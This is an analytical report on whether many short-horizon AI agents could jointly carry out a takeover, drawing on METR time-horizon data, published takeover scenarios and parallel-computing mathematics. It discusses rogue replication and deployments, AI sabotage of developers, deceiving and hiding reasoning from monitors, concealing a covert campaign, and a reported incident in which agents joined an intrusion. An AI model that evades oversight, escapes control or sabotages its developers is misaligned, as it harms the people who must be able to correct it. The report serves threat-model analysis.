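# Long Projects and Short Tasks: Could Many Short-Horizon AI Agents Carry Out a Takeover?

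## What task length measures, and why takeover work raises the question

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against its will. The wider term "disempowerment" also covers a gradual loss of control that no person or AI planned. Both were specialist worries until recently. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* collected statements from prominent researchers who now treat takeover as a near-term danger. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The magazine called that timing an outlier and reported that most people in the field expect such extreme risks to be a few years off.

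Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave the magazine's other main argument, in which AI systems speed up AI research until the resulting systems can easily overpower humanity. That argument depends on systems far stronger than today's. But systems not much stronger than today's might also carry out a takeover if a very large number of copies each did a small part of the work.

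The best-known measure of AI ability, the length of the tasks a system can complete, seems to count against a takeover by short-horizon agents. The strongest system in METR's published measurements up to May 2026 completes, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person two working days or somewhat more. Seizing control of a country, let alone the world, would take a large organisation years. At METR's rate of 167 working hours to the month, a person-year is about 2,000 hours, so two days is less than one per cent of it. A campaign of a hundred person-years, a round number chosen for illustration, would take more than 12,000 times as much work as a two-day task.

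That gap may offer less protection than it seems to, because large companies and armies do work that none of their members could do alone. How much protection it offers depends on how well the work of a takeover splits into short tasks, and on what exactly the two-day figure measures.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tests AI agents rather than models alone. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act over many steps. For example, it might run a command, read the output, edit a file and run the command again. The software around the model is called the scaffold. A simple scaffold supplies the tools and manages the loop. More elaborate ones also store notes, divide up the work and start further agents.

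An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured as the time a skilled human would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took nine minutes. One eight-hour task was to write custom code for graphics processors so that a program for testing trading strategies ran about thirty times faster.

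The researchers timed human professionals, who had about five years of relevant experience on average, on most of the tasks. They took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Each agent then attempted every task about eight times. For each agent, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. By this method, GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The horizon doubled about every seven months over those six years.

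A 50% success rate is low for most purposes. When Kwa and colleagues measured the horizons at which agents succeed 80% of the time, they were four to six times shorter. They could not measure horizons at 95% or 99% with any confidence, because that would take many more tasks.

Running a task many times and keeping the successes would only partly make up for a 50% success rate, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes did on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra copies would help with the mixed third if somebody could tell a good attempt from a bad one, but they would probably do little for the tasks the agent always failed.

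### What the number does not mean

An AI system's time horizon is the amount of "serial human labor" it can replace with a 50% success rate, as Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the 2025 paper, put it in a January 2026 note for METR on common misreadings of the measure. "Serial" means that one person works straight through the job, so the measure doesn't cover labour that a hundred people could do side by side. METR says the time horizon is not the length of time an agent can run on its own. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than humans do, partly because they take fewer actions.

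METR defines a task as a coherent unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent parts. It therefore counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. It treats a search for a few items in ten million words of text the same way, since many readers could each take a portion. Its contrasting example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

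Much real work lies between the maths problems and the debugging. An accounting system is not trivial to split into parts, but software firms do split the work, using specifications, agreed interfaces and some rework. Under METR's rule, such a job counts as a long task. An agent that fails at a 40-hour task of this kind cannot do the job alone, but its failure is weak evidence about what twenty agents with a good plan would do. For this reason, some researchers have proposed redefining the horizon.

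The human times also depend on who does the task. METR's testers started each task without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would. Kwa and colleagues tried agents on issues from METR's own code and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times. On that evidence, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours might take an insider one to three.

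A time horizon measured on software tasks also doesn't carry over to everything else. Kwa reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to use a computer by looking at the screen, and a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the physical world. A takeover would presumably involve a good deal of work other than software.

### Current values

In May 2026 METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure is best taken as a lower bound. The task suite has few long tasks, and their lengths are uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. Estimates well below 16 hours are also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus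 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But equal steps along the trend may not be equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take humans longer are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five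 hours.

METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks, some of them more open-ended, that would take humans far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but judgment was weaker. When models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This result is more relevant to takeover than a coding score is, because strategy against an opponent is also work whose quality no program can score.

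For models newer than Mythos Preview, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a different kind of estimate. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that the most powerful available models can do tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. He inferred this from Anthropic's internal index of model capability and did not time anyone on tasks of that length.

Ramez Naam thinks all such figures overstate what the models can do. In records of real research tasks inside AI companies, he finds that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted the OpenAI figure upward. Agents manage longer tasks at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and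 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. The October figures roughly imply a 50% time horizon of two or three hours, well short of 16 hours. Context may explain some of the difference, if OpenAI estimates task times for researchers who already know the code. The rest is probably because real work is messier, and Kwa and colleagues had already found that agents do worse on messy tasks.

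So "a day or two" is a fair summary of the benchmark, but generous for the work companies actually give agents. Even the lower figures have roughly doubled in seven months.

### Total work, serial depth and the indivisible piece

One reason to measure task length is that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes. If that is right, cutting a long job into short ones is an obvious remedy, though how well it works depends on the job.

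The total work of building a house, for example, is the sum of the hours worked by the diggers, bricklayers, roofers, electricians and painters. Adding workers does not reduce the total, but each worker does a smaller share.

A project's serial depth is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. In building a house, the foundations have to set before the walls go up, the walls have to be up before the roof goes on, and the roof has to be on before the plastering starts. Adding more bricklayers would not shorten that chain.

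The indivisible piece is the longest stretch of work that one worker must do without a handoff, because they can't write down what they know well enough for a successor to continue. In a handoff, one worker passes unfinished work to another through notes, files or messages. Suppose the electrician leaves halfway through the wiring. If she has labelled the cables and drawn a diagram, a colleague can carry on the next morning and lose very little. If she kept the layout in her head, her colleague has to trace every cable or start again, so the wiring was in practice a one-person job. For AI agents, the successor is often a fresh session of the same model, which can use only what the last session stored.

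The time horizon matters differently for each of these quantities. Whether agents can complete the total work depends mostly on how many of them someone can afford to run. A deep chain may consist entirely of short steps, so agents with short horizons can work through it, although an early mistake may spoil everything that follows. Their speed even helps, except when they have to wait for something like concrete to set. The horizon directly limits which indivisible pieces agents can complete. If the longest one in a project would take a person ten hours, an agent with a 16-hour horizon has a better than even chance of completing it, at least on work like METR's tasks. If it would take six months, adding more agents of the same kind does not help.

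Comparing two days with an organisation's years of labour therefore means comparing one worker's stint with everyone's total. A more useful comparison is between two days and the longest indivisible piece of a takeover. The length of that piece doesn't depend only on the nature of the work, because better notes shorten it, as the electrician's diagram did.

Kwa notes that all the tasks in METR's suite are self-contained and none involves any back-and-forth with a person, whereas most of the months-long tasks that humans do require collaboration. He asks whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone for three years. He says this question has no right answer on the present tasks.

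## The work that takeover scenarios assume

Published takeover scenarios describe in detail how many AI workers there might be and how fast they would run. They contain much less detail about the longest piece of work any one worker would have to do, or how workers would hand unfinished work to each other. The best-known scenarios avoid the problem by assuming that the workers have human-level ability or better from the start.

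### Winning by numbers

In the older story of AI takeover, a single system becomes so much more intelligent than people that it can outplan them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems no more intelligent than humans could also defeat humanity if there were enough of them.

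He imagined a system that arrives around 2036 and can do more or less any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer. He based his estimate of how many copies could run on a report by Cotra about how much computing such a system would need. He assumed that training the system takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or some 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

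Changing either input changes the count proportionally. Cotra's central estimate of the running cost was ten times the one Karnofsky used, which by itself would cut the count to 30 million. But Karnofsky thought her central assumptions together would give a larger number than his, presumably because her estimate of the training cost was also much higher. He also thought the population might quickly grow from 300 million to billions, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and do research on running themselves more cheaply.

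The AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario would then need somewhere to run that humans could not shut down. He called this an "AI headquarters" and suggested that human allies might own it on paper. From there the AIs would make money, recruit more people, develop weapons, and build or take over military equipment until they could overpower everyone else. Until then, most of them would behave well and wait, as participants in a revolution often do.

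Karnofsky spends little of the essay on how hundreds of millions of workers would organise themselves. In a footnote, he wrote that there seemed to be many options, such as opening email accounts and writing to each other. That may be fair for the human-level remote workers he had in mind, who can hold a job for years, remember what went wrong months ago and take over a colleague's half-finished project. An agent with a horizon of a day or two can't do all of that. So we can use his count to estimate how much labour short-horizon agents might supply, but his conclusion depends on an ability they lack.

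Karnofsky put the argument more simply in a 2023 interview, saying that people who doubt the idea of superintelligence should forget about it, because AIs equal to the most capable humans could take control if they outnumbered us (Wiblin and Harris 2023, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*). He also reminded listeners that he is married to the president of Anthropic.

### What running costs do to the count

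Karnofsky's calculation assumes a system that is expensive to train but very cheap to run. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have made that assumption less safe. OpenAI's o3 cost roughly $3,000 per task in its most expensive setting. If the first human-level systems are similarly expensive to run, their developers may not be able to afford hundreds of millions of copies.

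If each copy took a hundred times as much computing to run as Karnofsky assumed, the same budget would support about three million copies for a year, roughly the size of the US armed forces. At a thousand times, it would support 300,000. These are still enormous workforces, though no longer comparable to the world's population. Money would limit rogue agents sooner than it would limit a large company. A million tasks at $3,000 each would cost $3 billion, which a leading AI developer could afford but a group of escaped agents living on its earnings probably could not.

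One reply to the objection is that much of the extra spending at run time goes to more or longer attempts at the same problem, which is already a way of putting many workers on one job. On this view, high running costs mean fewer but better workers, and a takeover that contains long indivisible pieces might go better with those. However, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it allowed up to 32 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each attempt at a task and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. At least for that model, spending more on each task did not make the horizon much longer.

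### Fewer copies at higher speed

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its workforce is far smaller and much faster than Karnofsky's. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, a model nearly as good as the best human research engineers and only slightly worse than the best hackers. Thousands of copies can look for security weaknesses at once. The company's safety team concludes that an escaped Agent-2 might be able to copy itself to other servers and evade detection, but doubts how well it would manage as weeks passed.

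In March of the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up thirtyfold. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running at 50 times human speed, according to Knowt's study notes on the scenario, also titled *AI 2027*.

Even in the story, Agent-3's copies make OpenBrain's research on algorithms go only four times as fast, though they are equivalent to 1.5 million top coders working at ordinary speed. This is because other parts of the research hold up progress and extra coding brings diminishing returns.

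The scenario also gives its agents long horizons. Its forecast for March 2027 roughly follows a trend in which AI systems succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that would take a skilled person years. The best systems METR has measured are nowhere near that, so AI 2027 describes large numbers of agents and long horizons arriving together. It barely covers large numbers of agents without long horizons, except perhaps in its doubts about Agent-2.

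### What evaluators look for

Because METR judges real models, it looks for abilities that would have to come before a takeover. In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as in its earlier evaluation of GPT-5, METR considered two precursors that it thought would make takeover significantly more plausible. One is AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other is rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and evade attempts to shut them down.

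METR judged a tenfold speed-up unlikely and rogue replication very unlikely within six months. It estimated the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, and an aggressive extrapolation of the trend in OpenAI's models reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR treated 20 hours as a safe upper bound and wrote that even that horizon was below what it considered necessary for catastrophic risk by either route.

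METR's doubts about rogue replication concerned opposition as well as task length. Rogue agents would have to hide from law enforcement and fraud investigators, and METR expected this to require much more reliability, in much more complex operations, than a benchmark measures. It noted that agents able to solve hour-long coding problems had also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR thought a tenfold speed-up of research was unlikely because, if people still have to review and correct what the agents write, reviewing alone can take more than a tenth of the time that writing it would have taken.

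The 20-hour ceiling quickly became outdated. The following spring, METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and Todd's estimate for newer models is well above 20. METR never said how long a horizon would be enough, so passing 20 hours doesn't show that rogue replication has become feasible. But the reassurance now depends on models doing worse on messier real work than on benchmarks. METR also inferred the difficulty of the whole operation from the horizon of a single agent, without considering what a group might manage.

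METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) addressed that question more directly. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. It concluded that the models could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. METR expected the achievable robustness to increase substantially within months. The findings should be treated with some caution because the companies could redact their own information and could have left the exercise silently.

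METR noted that AI systems might also contribute to a takeover without either precursor, by sabotaging AI developers or other institutions that use agents heavily. Undetected sabotage could make it harder for people to prevent a takeover later. METR had assessed this risk for GPT-5 but left it out of the later evaluation, partly because deciding which kinds of sabotage to include was hard.

An agent that commits sabotage on the job already has access and computing power, and a single harmful act could be quite short, but doing it unnoticed is difficult. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was unlikely to have sabotaged METR's own tests in any sophisticated way, because the model was unreliable on longer tasks and because current agents are bad at hiding sophisticated reasoning from monitors. Running more copies would not help much with either problem.

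### Running the economy and winning a war

The most demanding scenarios assume an AI workforce that needs no human help. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defined such a milestone in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), using Cotra's notion of "parity". This is the point at which an organisation would be better off firing all the humans who work in a field than going back to the AI of 2020. Humans may still be useful at that point, but they are collectively worth less than the AIs.

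Greenblatt's milestone, "AI stack + conflict parity", applies this to everything needed to maintain and improve AI and to win wars. That covers mining, construction, manufacturing, research in fields such as energy, materials and robotics, and military strategy, tactics and logistics. It requires fully autonomous manufacturing. His median date for it was late 2034, compared with early 2031 for parity in AI research alone. Cotra's median for a similar milestone that leaves out war-fighting was mid-2032. Greenblatt cautioned that his numbers shifted moderately within a week of thinking about them.

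This definition is based on what the AIs produce collectively, so in principle a large, well-organised group of short-horizon agents would qualify. It also covers physical industry and command in war, which are very different from the software tasks on which METR measures horizons.

Parity of this kind would remove the AIs' need for human workers, but a takeover could come well before then. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs recruit human allies and use hardware that humans built. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt said the most plausible story was one in which humans "give the AIs everything they need". The AIs sabotage the research that would reveal their real aims, and otherwise do useful work while people gladly build the industry for them. Humans supply nearly all the person-years of labour in this story. The AIs still have to keep up a long deception, and the total amount of labour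 is a very poor guide to how hard that is.

### Paths that need no long plan

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that even incremental AI progress could lead to an existential catastrophe without any conspiracy, by gradually eroding human influence over the systems that run society. Economies and states now depend on people's work and participation, which gives people influence over them. As AI takes over those functions, that influence weakens, even if no AI system is hostile and no single advance transforms the technology.

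A similar path in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) begins with businesses adopting AI widely. The AI displaces workers, and eventually many people cannot afford what they need to survive. The paper classifies this risk as unintentional and multi-agent, and lists the competence of the AI systems as "variable".

On this path the difference between one agent's horizon and the total work hardly matters, because a million firms can each replace a few workers without knowing about each other. There is no overall plan to keep track of, and the agents have nothing to hide. The AI still has to be good enough for firms to prefer it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while agents could do only short tasks, people would presumably keep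 the jobs made up of long tasks that cannot be divided. Many of those jobs involve deciding what an organisation does. Firms could also reorganise work so that fewer such jobs remained, which would leave fewer people with influence.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues suggested a path that depends more on coordination, in which general capability might first appear in groups of agents that have complementary skills but are not general individually. In that case, testing each agent separately could miss what the group can do. This possibility matters most for a takeover by short-horizon agents, though a group with many kinds of skill may still have no agent that can carry a long piece of work from beginning to end.

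### The main components

The components in the table come mostly from Karnofsky's appendix. The classification is original to this report and is based on general reasoning about each kind of work, not measurements.

| Component | Are its parts independent? | What must it wait for? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing resources | Mostly. One server can run whether or not another does. | Money or access, and chips that somebody has already made |
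| Money | Mostly, while the sums are small. Large sums attract attention to the whole. | Customers, markets and payment checks |
| Intrusion | The search for weaknesses splits well. Work inside one target is a chain of steps. | The discovery of a weakness, and whatever defenders do next |
| Persuasion and recruitment | Different people are separate tasks. Each relationship is a chain. | Trust, and people's own decisions |
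| Concealment | No. One agent's mistake can expose the others. | Nothing at the start, but it must last as long as the campaign does |
| Physical industry | Partly. Several sites can go up at once, but each is a long chain. | Money, land, machines, materials, construction and testing |

Extra workers help most with getting money and computing resources, searching for weaknesses and making first approaches to possible allies. Failures in these tasks often do little damage, because another agent can try elsewhere. The clearest recent evidence is for intrusion, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Much of the work in physical industry can also be divided, but more agents don't make concrete and machine tools arrive faster, and even the best-funded human programmes have taken years.

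Concealment gets harder as the workforce grows. Suppose that each of 30,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a mistake that gives the campaign away, and that the mistakes are independent. The chance that none of them makes one is about 5%, compared with about 74% for 3,000 agents. The numbers are invented, but adding agents raises the risk of exposure in any campaign whose members all know about it.

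Karnofsky would answer that exposure need not end a takeover attempt. He expected scattered incidents in which AI systems would cause trouble but the world would keep using AI, and he thought the full nature of a threat could stay unclear even after people had noticed it. That seems right for the early stages but less convincing for an open seizure of power, which is a one-chance step (one whose failure cannot be undone or retried).

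Short horizons also make a secret plan harder to sustain. A long-lived conspirator can remember the plan, but an agent that starts afresh every few hours has to read it somewhere or work it out again. Written notes would let short-horizon agents carry on a long campaign, but investigators could find the notes. Agents that each arrived at the plan independently would leave less evidence, but they could not easily coordinate on details or timing.

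### How much labour there already is

The amount of work agents could supply is easier to estimate. In September 2026 Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. If an agent-hour were worth a person-hour, those agents would supply 720,000 hours a day. At 2,000 hours to the person-year, that is 360 person-years a day, so a campaign requiring 100 person-years would take less than seven hours.

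An agent-hour can be worth more than a person-hour because agents work fast when they succeed. It can also be worth less, because a running agent may be waiting for a program to finish, repeating another agent's work or working on something that will fail. If agents worked three times as fast as people, spent two-thirds of their time waiting or repeating work, and failed at half of what they attempted, the 360 person-years would shrink to 180. At the same speed, with a third of their time lost and a fifth of their attempts failing, the total would grow to 576. These rates are only illustrative, so neither figure is a reliable estimate.

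Better estimates of speed and success would not fix the calculation, because hours of work are not interchangeable. Thirty thousand copies of one model would tend to fail at the same things, so assigning more copies to a task the model always fails adds hours but no progress. Some steps must also be done in order, which limits how much any number of workers can speed up a project. By the same arithmetic, the 1.5 million coder-equivalents in AI 2027 would supply 18,000 person-years of work a day, but in the story they only quadruple the pace of research.

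Anthropic's agents also work on tasks that Anthropic set, on hardware it controls, so a covert campaign could use only the hours that such agents diverted without anyone noticing. METR concluded that internal agents could start small rogue deployments but not make them highly robust, which suggests that the diverted hours were a small fraction of the total, at least in early 2026.

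## The mathematics of dividing long projects

Thirty thousand agents could supply 100 person-years of labour in under seven hours, but they could finish a 100-person-year project in that time only if no part had to wait for another, and in most projects some parts do. Computer scientists worked out decades ago how much such dependencies slow a program that runs on many processors. The same mathematics applies to a project with many workers, under a few assumptions.

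### Total work and serial depth

We can draw the project as a graph. Each dot is a piece of work that takes a certain number of hours, and an arrow runs from one dot to another if the second piece can't start before the first ends. The total work, W, is the sum of the hours on all the dots. The serial depth, D, is the largest total number of hours along any path of arrows.

*Parallel Algorithms*, a textbook chapter that calls these quantities work and span, gives the example of a small program with 17 steps of equal length, eight of them on its longest chain. No number of processors can run the program more than 17/8, or about 2.1, times as fast as one processor can. The chapter also explains how to calculate the work and depth of a large job from those of its parts. If one part must follow another, their work and depth both add up. If two parts can run at the same time, their work still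 adds up, but the depth is that of the deeper part.

P workers can do at most P hours of work in an hour, so they need at least W/P hours to finish W hours of work. They also need at least D hours, because even an unlimited workforce would take that long. The project therefore takes at least max(W/P, D) hours, the larger of the two.

The project takes at most W/P + D if no worker stands idle while some piece is ready to start. To see why, suppose all the work is cut into one-hour steps. In each hour when all P workers are busy, they complete P hours of work, so there can be at most W/P such hours. In every other hour, some workers are idle, so the others must already be working on every step that is ready. These steps always include the first step of the longest remaining chain, so the chain gets an hour shorter. This can happen at most D times. Blelloch (2009) gives both this upper limit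 and the lower limit in a set of lecture slides.

Suppose a campaign needs 100 person-years, or 200,000 hours, and its longest chain takes 1,000 hours. Both figures are invented. Suppose also that an agent does an hour of human work in an hour.

| Agents | W/P (hours) | Shortest possible time (hours) | Longest time if nobody idles needlessly (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
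| 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |

Going from 20 agents to 200 saves at least 8,000 hours, or about eleven months of round-the-clock work. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 saves at most 200 hours, or about eight days. With 30,000 agents, the campaign would take about six weeks instead of seven hours.

Where the time falls between 1,000 and 1,200 hours depends on the shape of the graph. If the project consisted of 200 separate chains of 1,000 hours each, 1,000 agents would finish in 1,000 hours, and 800 of them would have nothing to do. If the agents had to finish one 1,000-hour chain before starting anything else, they would need 1,199 hours. That is the upper limit given by a slightly tighter formula, D + (W − D)/P, which goes back to the mathematician Ronald Graham. *Bounding the Response Time of DAG Tasks Using Long Paths* (2022)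 notes that Graham's formula holds for any way of assigning the work that never leaves a worker idle while a task is ready to start.

So the agents would not need a brilliant manager to schedule their work. They could use a shared list of tasks that are ready to start, and the textbook proves that working through such a list takes at most twice as long as the best schedule. But the proof applies to an ideal machine whose processors are equally fast and coordinate with no overhead. It also assumes that the dependencies between tasks are already known. The code of a computer program determines which steps depend on which, but in a campaign against people who would resist it, finding the dependencies could be a large part of the work.

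### Amdahl's law

The best-known version of this argument comes from Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, who was arguing against building computers out of many processors. Amdahl (1967) estimated that about 40% of the instructions in typical programs were for managing data, and this work seemed to be sequential. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Data management alone would therefore limit a parallel computer to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one.

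Amdahl's paper contains no equations. In the formula now known as Amdahl's law, a job in which a fraction s of the work must be done serially runs 1/(s + (1 − s)/N) times as fast on N processors as on one. The speed-up can never exceed 1/s. In the 100-person-year campaign, the serial fraction is 1,000 hours out of 200,000, or 0.5%, so the speed-up can't exceed 200. With 1,000 agents, the campaign would run about 167 times as fast as with one.

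Larger serial fractions limit the speed-up much more. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model-Native Computing Architecture* that if 80% of a job can run in parallel, the speed-up never exceeds five. METR made the same kind of argument when it doubted a tenfold speed-up of AI research because of the time people spend reviewing.

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) use the formula as an upper limit on the speed-up from teams of AI agents, and the speed-ups they measured often fell short of it. Lin and colleagues propose a different formula for agent teams but call it an unvalidated back-of-envelope heuristic.

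Another objection to Amdahl is that people rarely use a bigger machine to do the same job faster. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) reported on three engineering simulations at Sandia National Laboratories with serial fractions of 0.4% to 0.8%. Amdahl's formula would allow them speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 on a machine with 1,024 processors. They achieved 1,016 to 1,021 because the researchers gave the larger machine a larger problem. Serial parts such as loading the program took about as long as before, while the parallel part grew with the machine.

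Gustafson therefore held the time fixed and asked how much more work gets done in it. If a share s′ of the time on the parallel machine goes to serial steps, N processors do N + (1 − N)s′ times as much work as one. Even if half the time went to serial steps, 1,000 agents would do about 500 times as much work as a single agent.

Some parts of a takeover would grow in this way. Raising money and searching for vulnerable computers have no fixed size, so ten times as many agents can go after ten times as many targets in the same time. Amdahl's version applies to tasks of a fixed size, such as building a particular factory or winning the trust of a particular official. But among thousands of possible targets, some will need a much shorter chain of steps than others, and an attacker who isn't committed to one target can choose those.

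### A long chain can consist of short pieces

None of these formulas contains a time horizon. The proof of the upper limit began by dividing all the work into one-hour steps. This is harmless for computers, because a processor can do one step after another for as long as necessary. For agents that can only handle short tasks, the main question is whether the work can be divided that way.

Two projects can each have 200,000 hours of work and a depth of 1,000 hours. The first consists of 200 independent chains of 1,000 one-hour links. The second consists of 200 independent jobs, each of which a single worker must do from beginning to end, over about six months of full-time work. The formulas give the same result for both projects. But an agent's horizon has to match the largest piece of work, not the whole chain, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon should be able to do most of the one-hour links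 and would have almost no chance with any of the six-month jobs.

For agents to pass a chain along like this, each one must record everything the next one needs, and the next one must be able to absorb that record well within its own horizon. Computer programs meet this condition easily because their whole state is a set of numbers, and in the textbook's ideal computer every processor can access the same memory. A chess game comes close, because the position on the board contains nearly everything a new player needs to choose a good move. An undercover police officer's relationship with an informant is much harder to hand over, because the file may record every meeting and still leave out how the informant behaves when he is lying.

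If the record of earlier work is lost, a project divided into short tasks can become one long task again. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in video prediction. A model that tracks every object's position and velocity can predict the next frame with a small calculation. If it loses track of an object that has gone out of view, it has to work forward again from the last reliable observation. Similarly, an agent that inherits bad notes has to reconstruct what its predecessors did, and if that takes longer than its horizon, the project stops there. Even good handoffs add overhead, which experiments with agent teams have begun to measure.

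### Errors and retries

A longer chain also has more steps that can fail. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time and any failure ruins the result, the chain succeeds 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). With 1,000 steps, the chance drops to about 1 in 23,000. For a 1,000-step chain to succeed half the time, each step would have to succeed 99.93% of the time.

This calculation makes long projects look hopeless for agents whose headline figure is a 50% success rate, but it assumes that failures go unnoticed or can't be corrected. Suppose instead that a step succeeds only half the time, but the agents notice each failure immediately and can try up to ten times. All ten tries fail about once in 1,000 cases, so 100 such steps in a row succeed about 91% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of success falls to 38% with ten tries per step, but it is 99.9% with twenty.

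Instead of retrying in sequence, twenty agents could attempt the same one-hour link at once and pass on whichever result is right. A 1,000-hour chain would still take 1,000 hours but would use 20,000 hours of labour, which adds about a tenth to the campaign's total. Surplus agents can therefore make the chain more reliable, even though they cannot shorten it.

Short-horizon agents can complete a long project only if they have an easy way to tell which results are right. If a chain of 100 steps, each with a 99% success rate, is checked only at the end, the agents need about 2.7 complete runs on average to get one good result. With a 50% success rate per step, they would need more than 10^30 runs, so the results have to be checked along the way.

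The checks also have to be very good. Suppose workers succeed at each step half the time and can retry as often as necessary, while a checker accepts all correct work but also lets through one failure in 100. It then accepts, on average, one wrong result for every 100 correct ones. Over 100 steps, the chance that every accepted result is correct is 37%, the same as for workers who succeed 99% of the time without any checks. If the checker lets through only one failure in 1,000, the chance is 90%. In such a chain, the quality of the checker matters more than the quality of the workers. Tests can do the checking in much of software. There is usually nothing comparable for judging a strategy or an ally's loyalty, although votes among several agents can sometimes help.

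Retries also help less if the failures are not independent. METR's GPT-5 agent, for example, failed some tasks on every attempt. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of being one the agents can never do, and they can manage all the others with retries. A chain of 100 steps then has a 37% chance of containing no impossible steps, however many times the agents retry. If there is one, they would have to find a way around it or get help from a person or a different model.

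### Steps with only one chance

Retries can't help with steps that allow only one attempt. If a plan includes one such step with a 50% chance of success, the plan has at most a 50% chance of succeeding, even if the agents do everything else perfectly. Five independent steps of this kind, each with an 80% chance, would limit the plan to about 33%.

Extra agents can still help beforehand by rehearsing the step, looking for mistakes in the plan or gathering information that makes success more likely. But the 50% time horizon is a poor guide to whether such a step will work. Going by the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found, an agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50% reliability might have a horizon of about three to four hours at 80%, and an attacker would presumably want better odds than 80% for a step whose failure could end the campaign.

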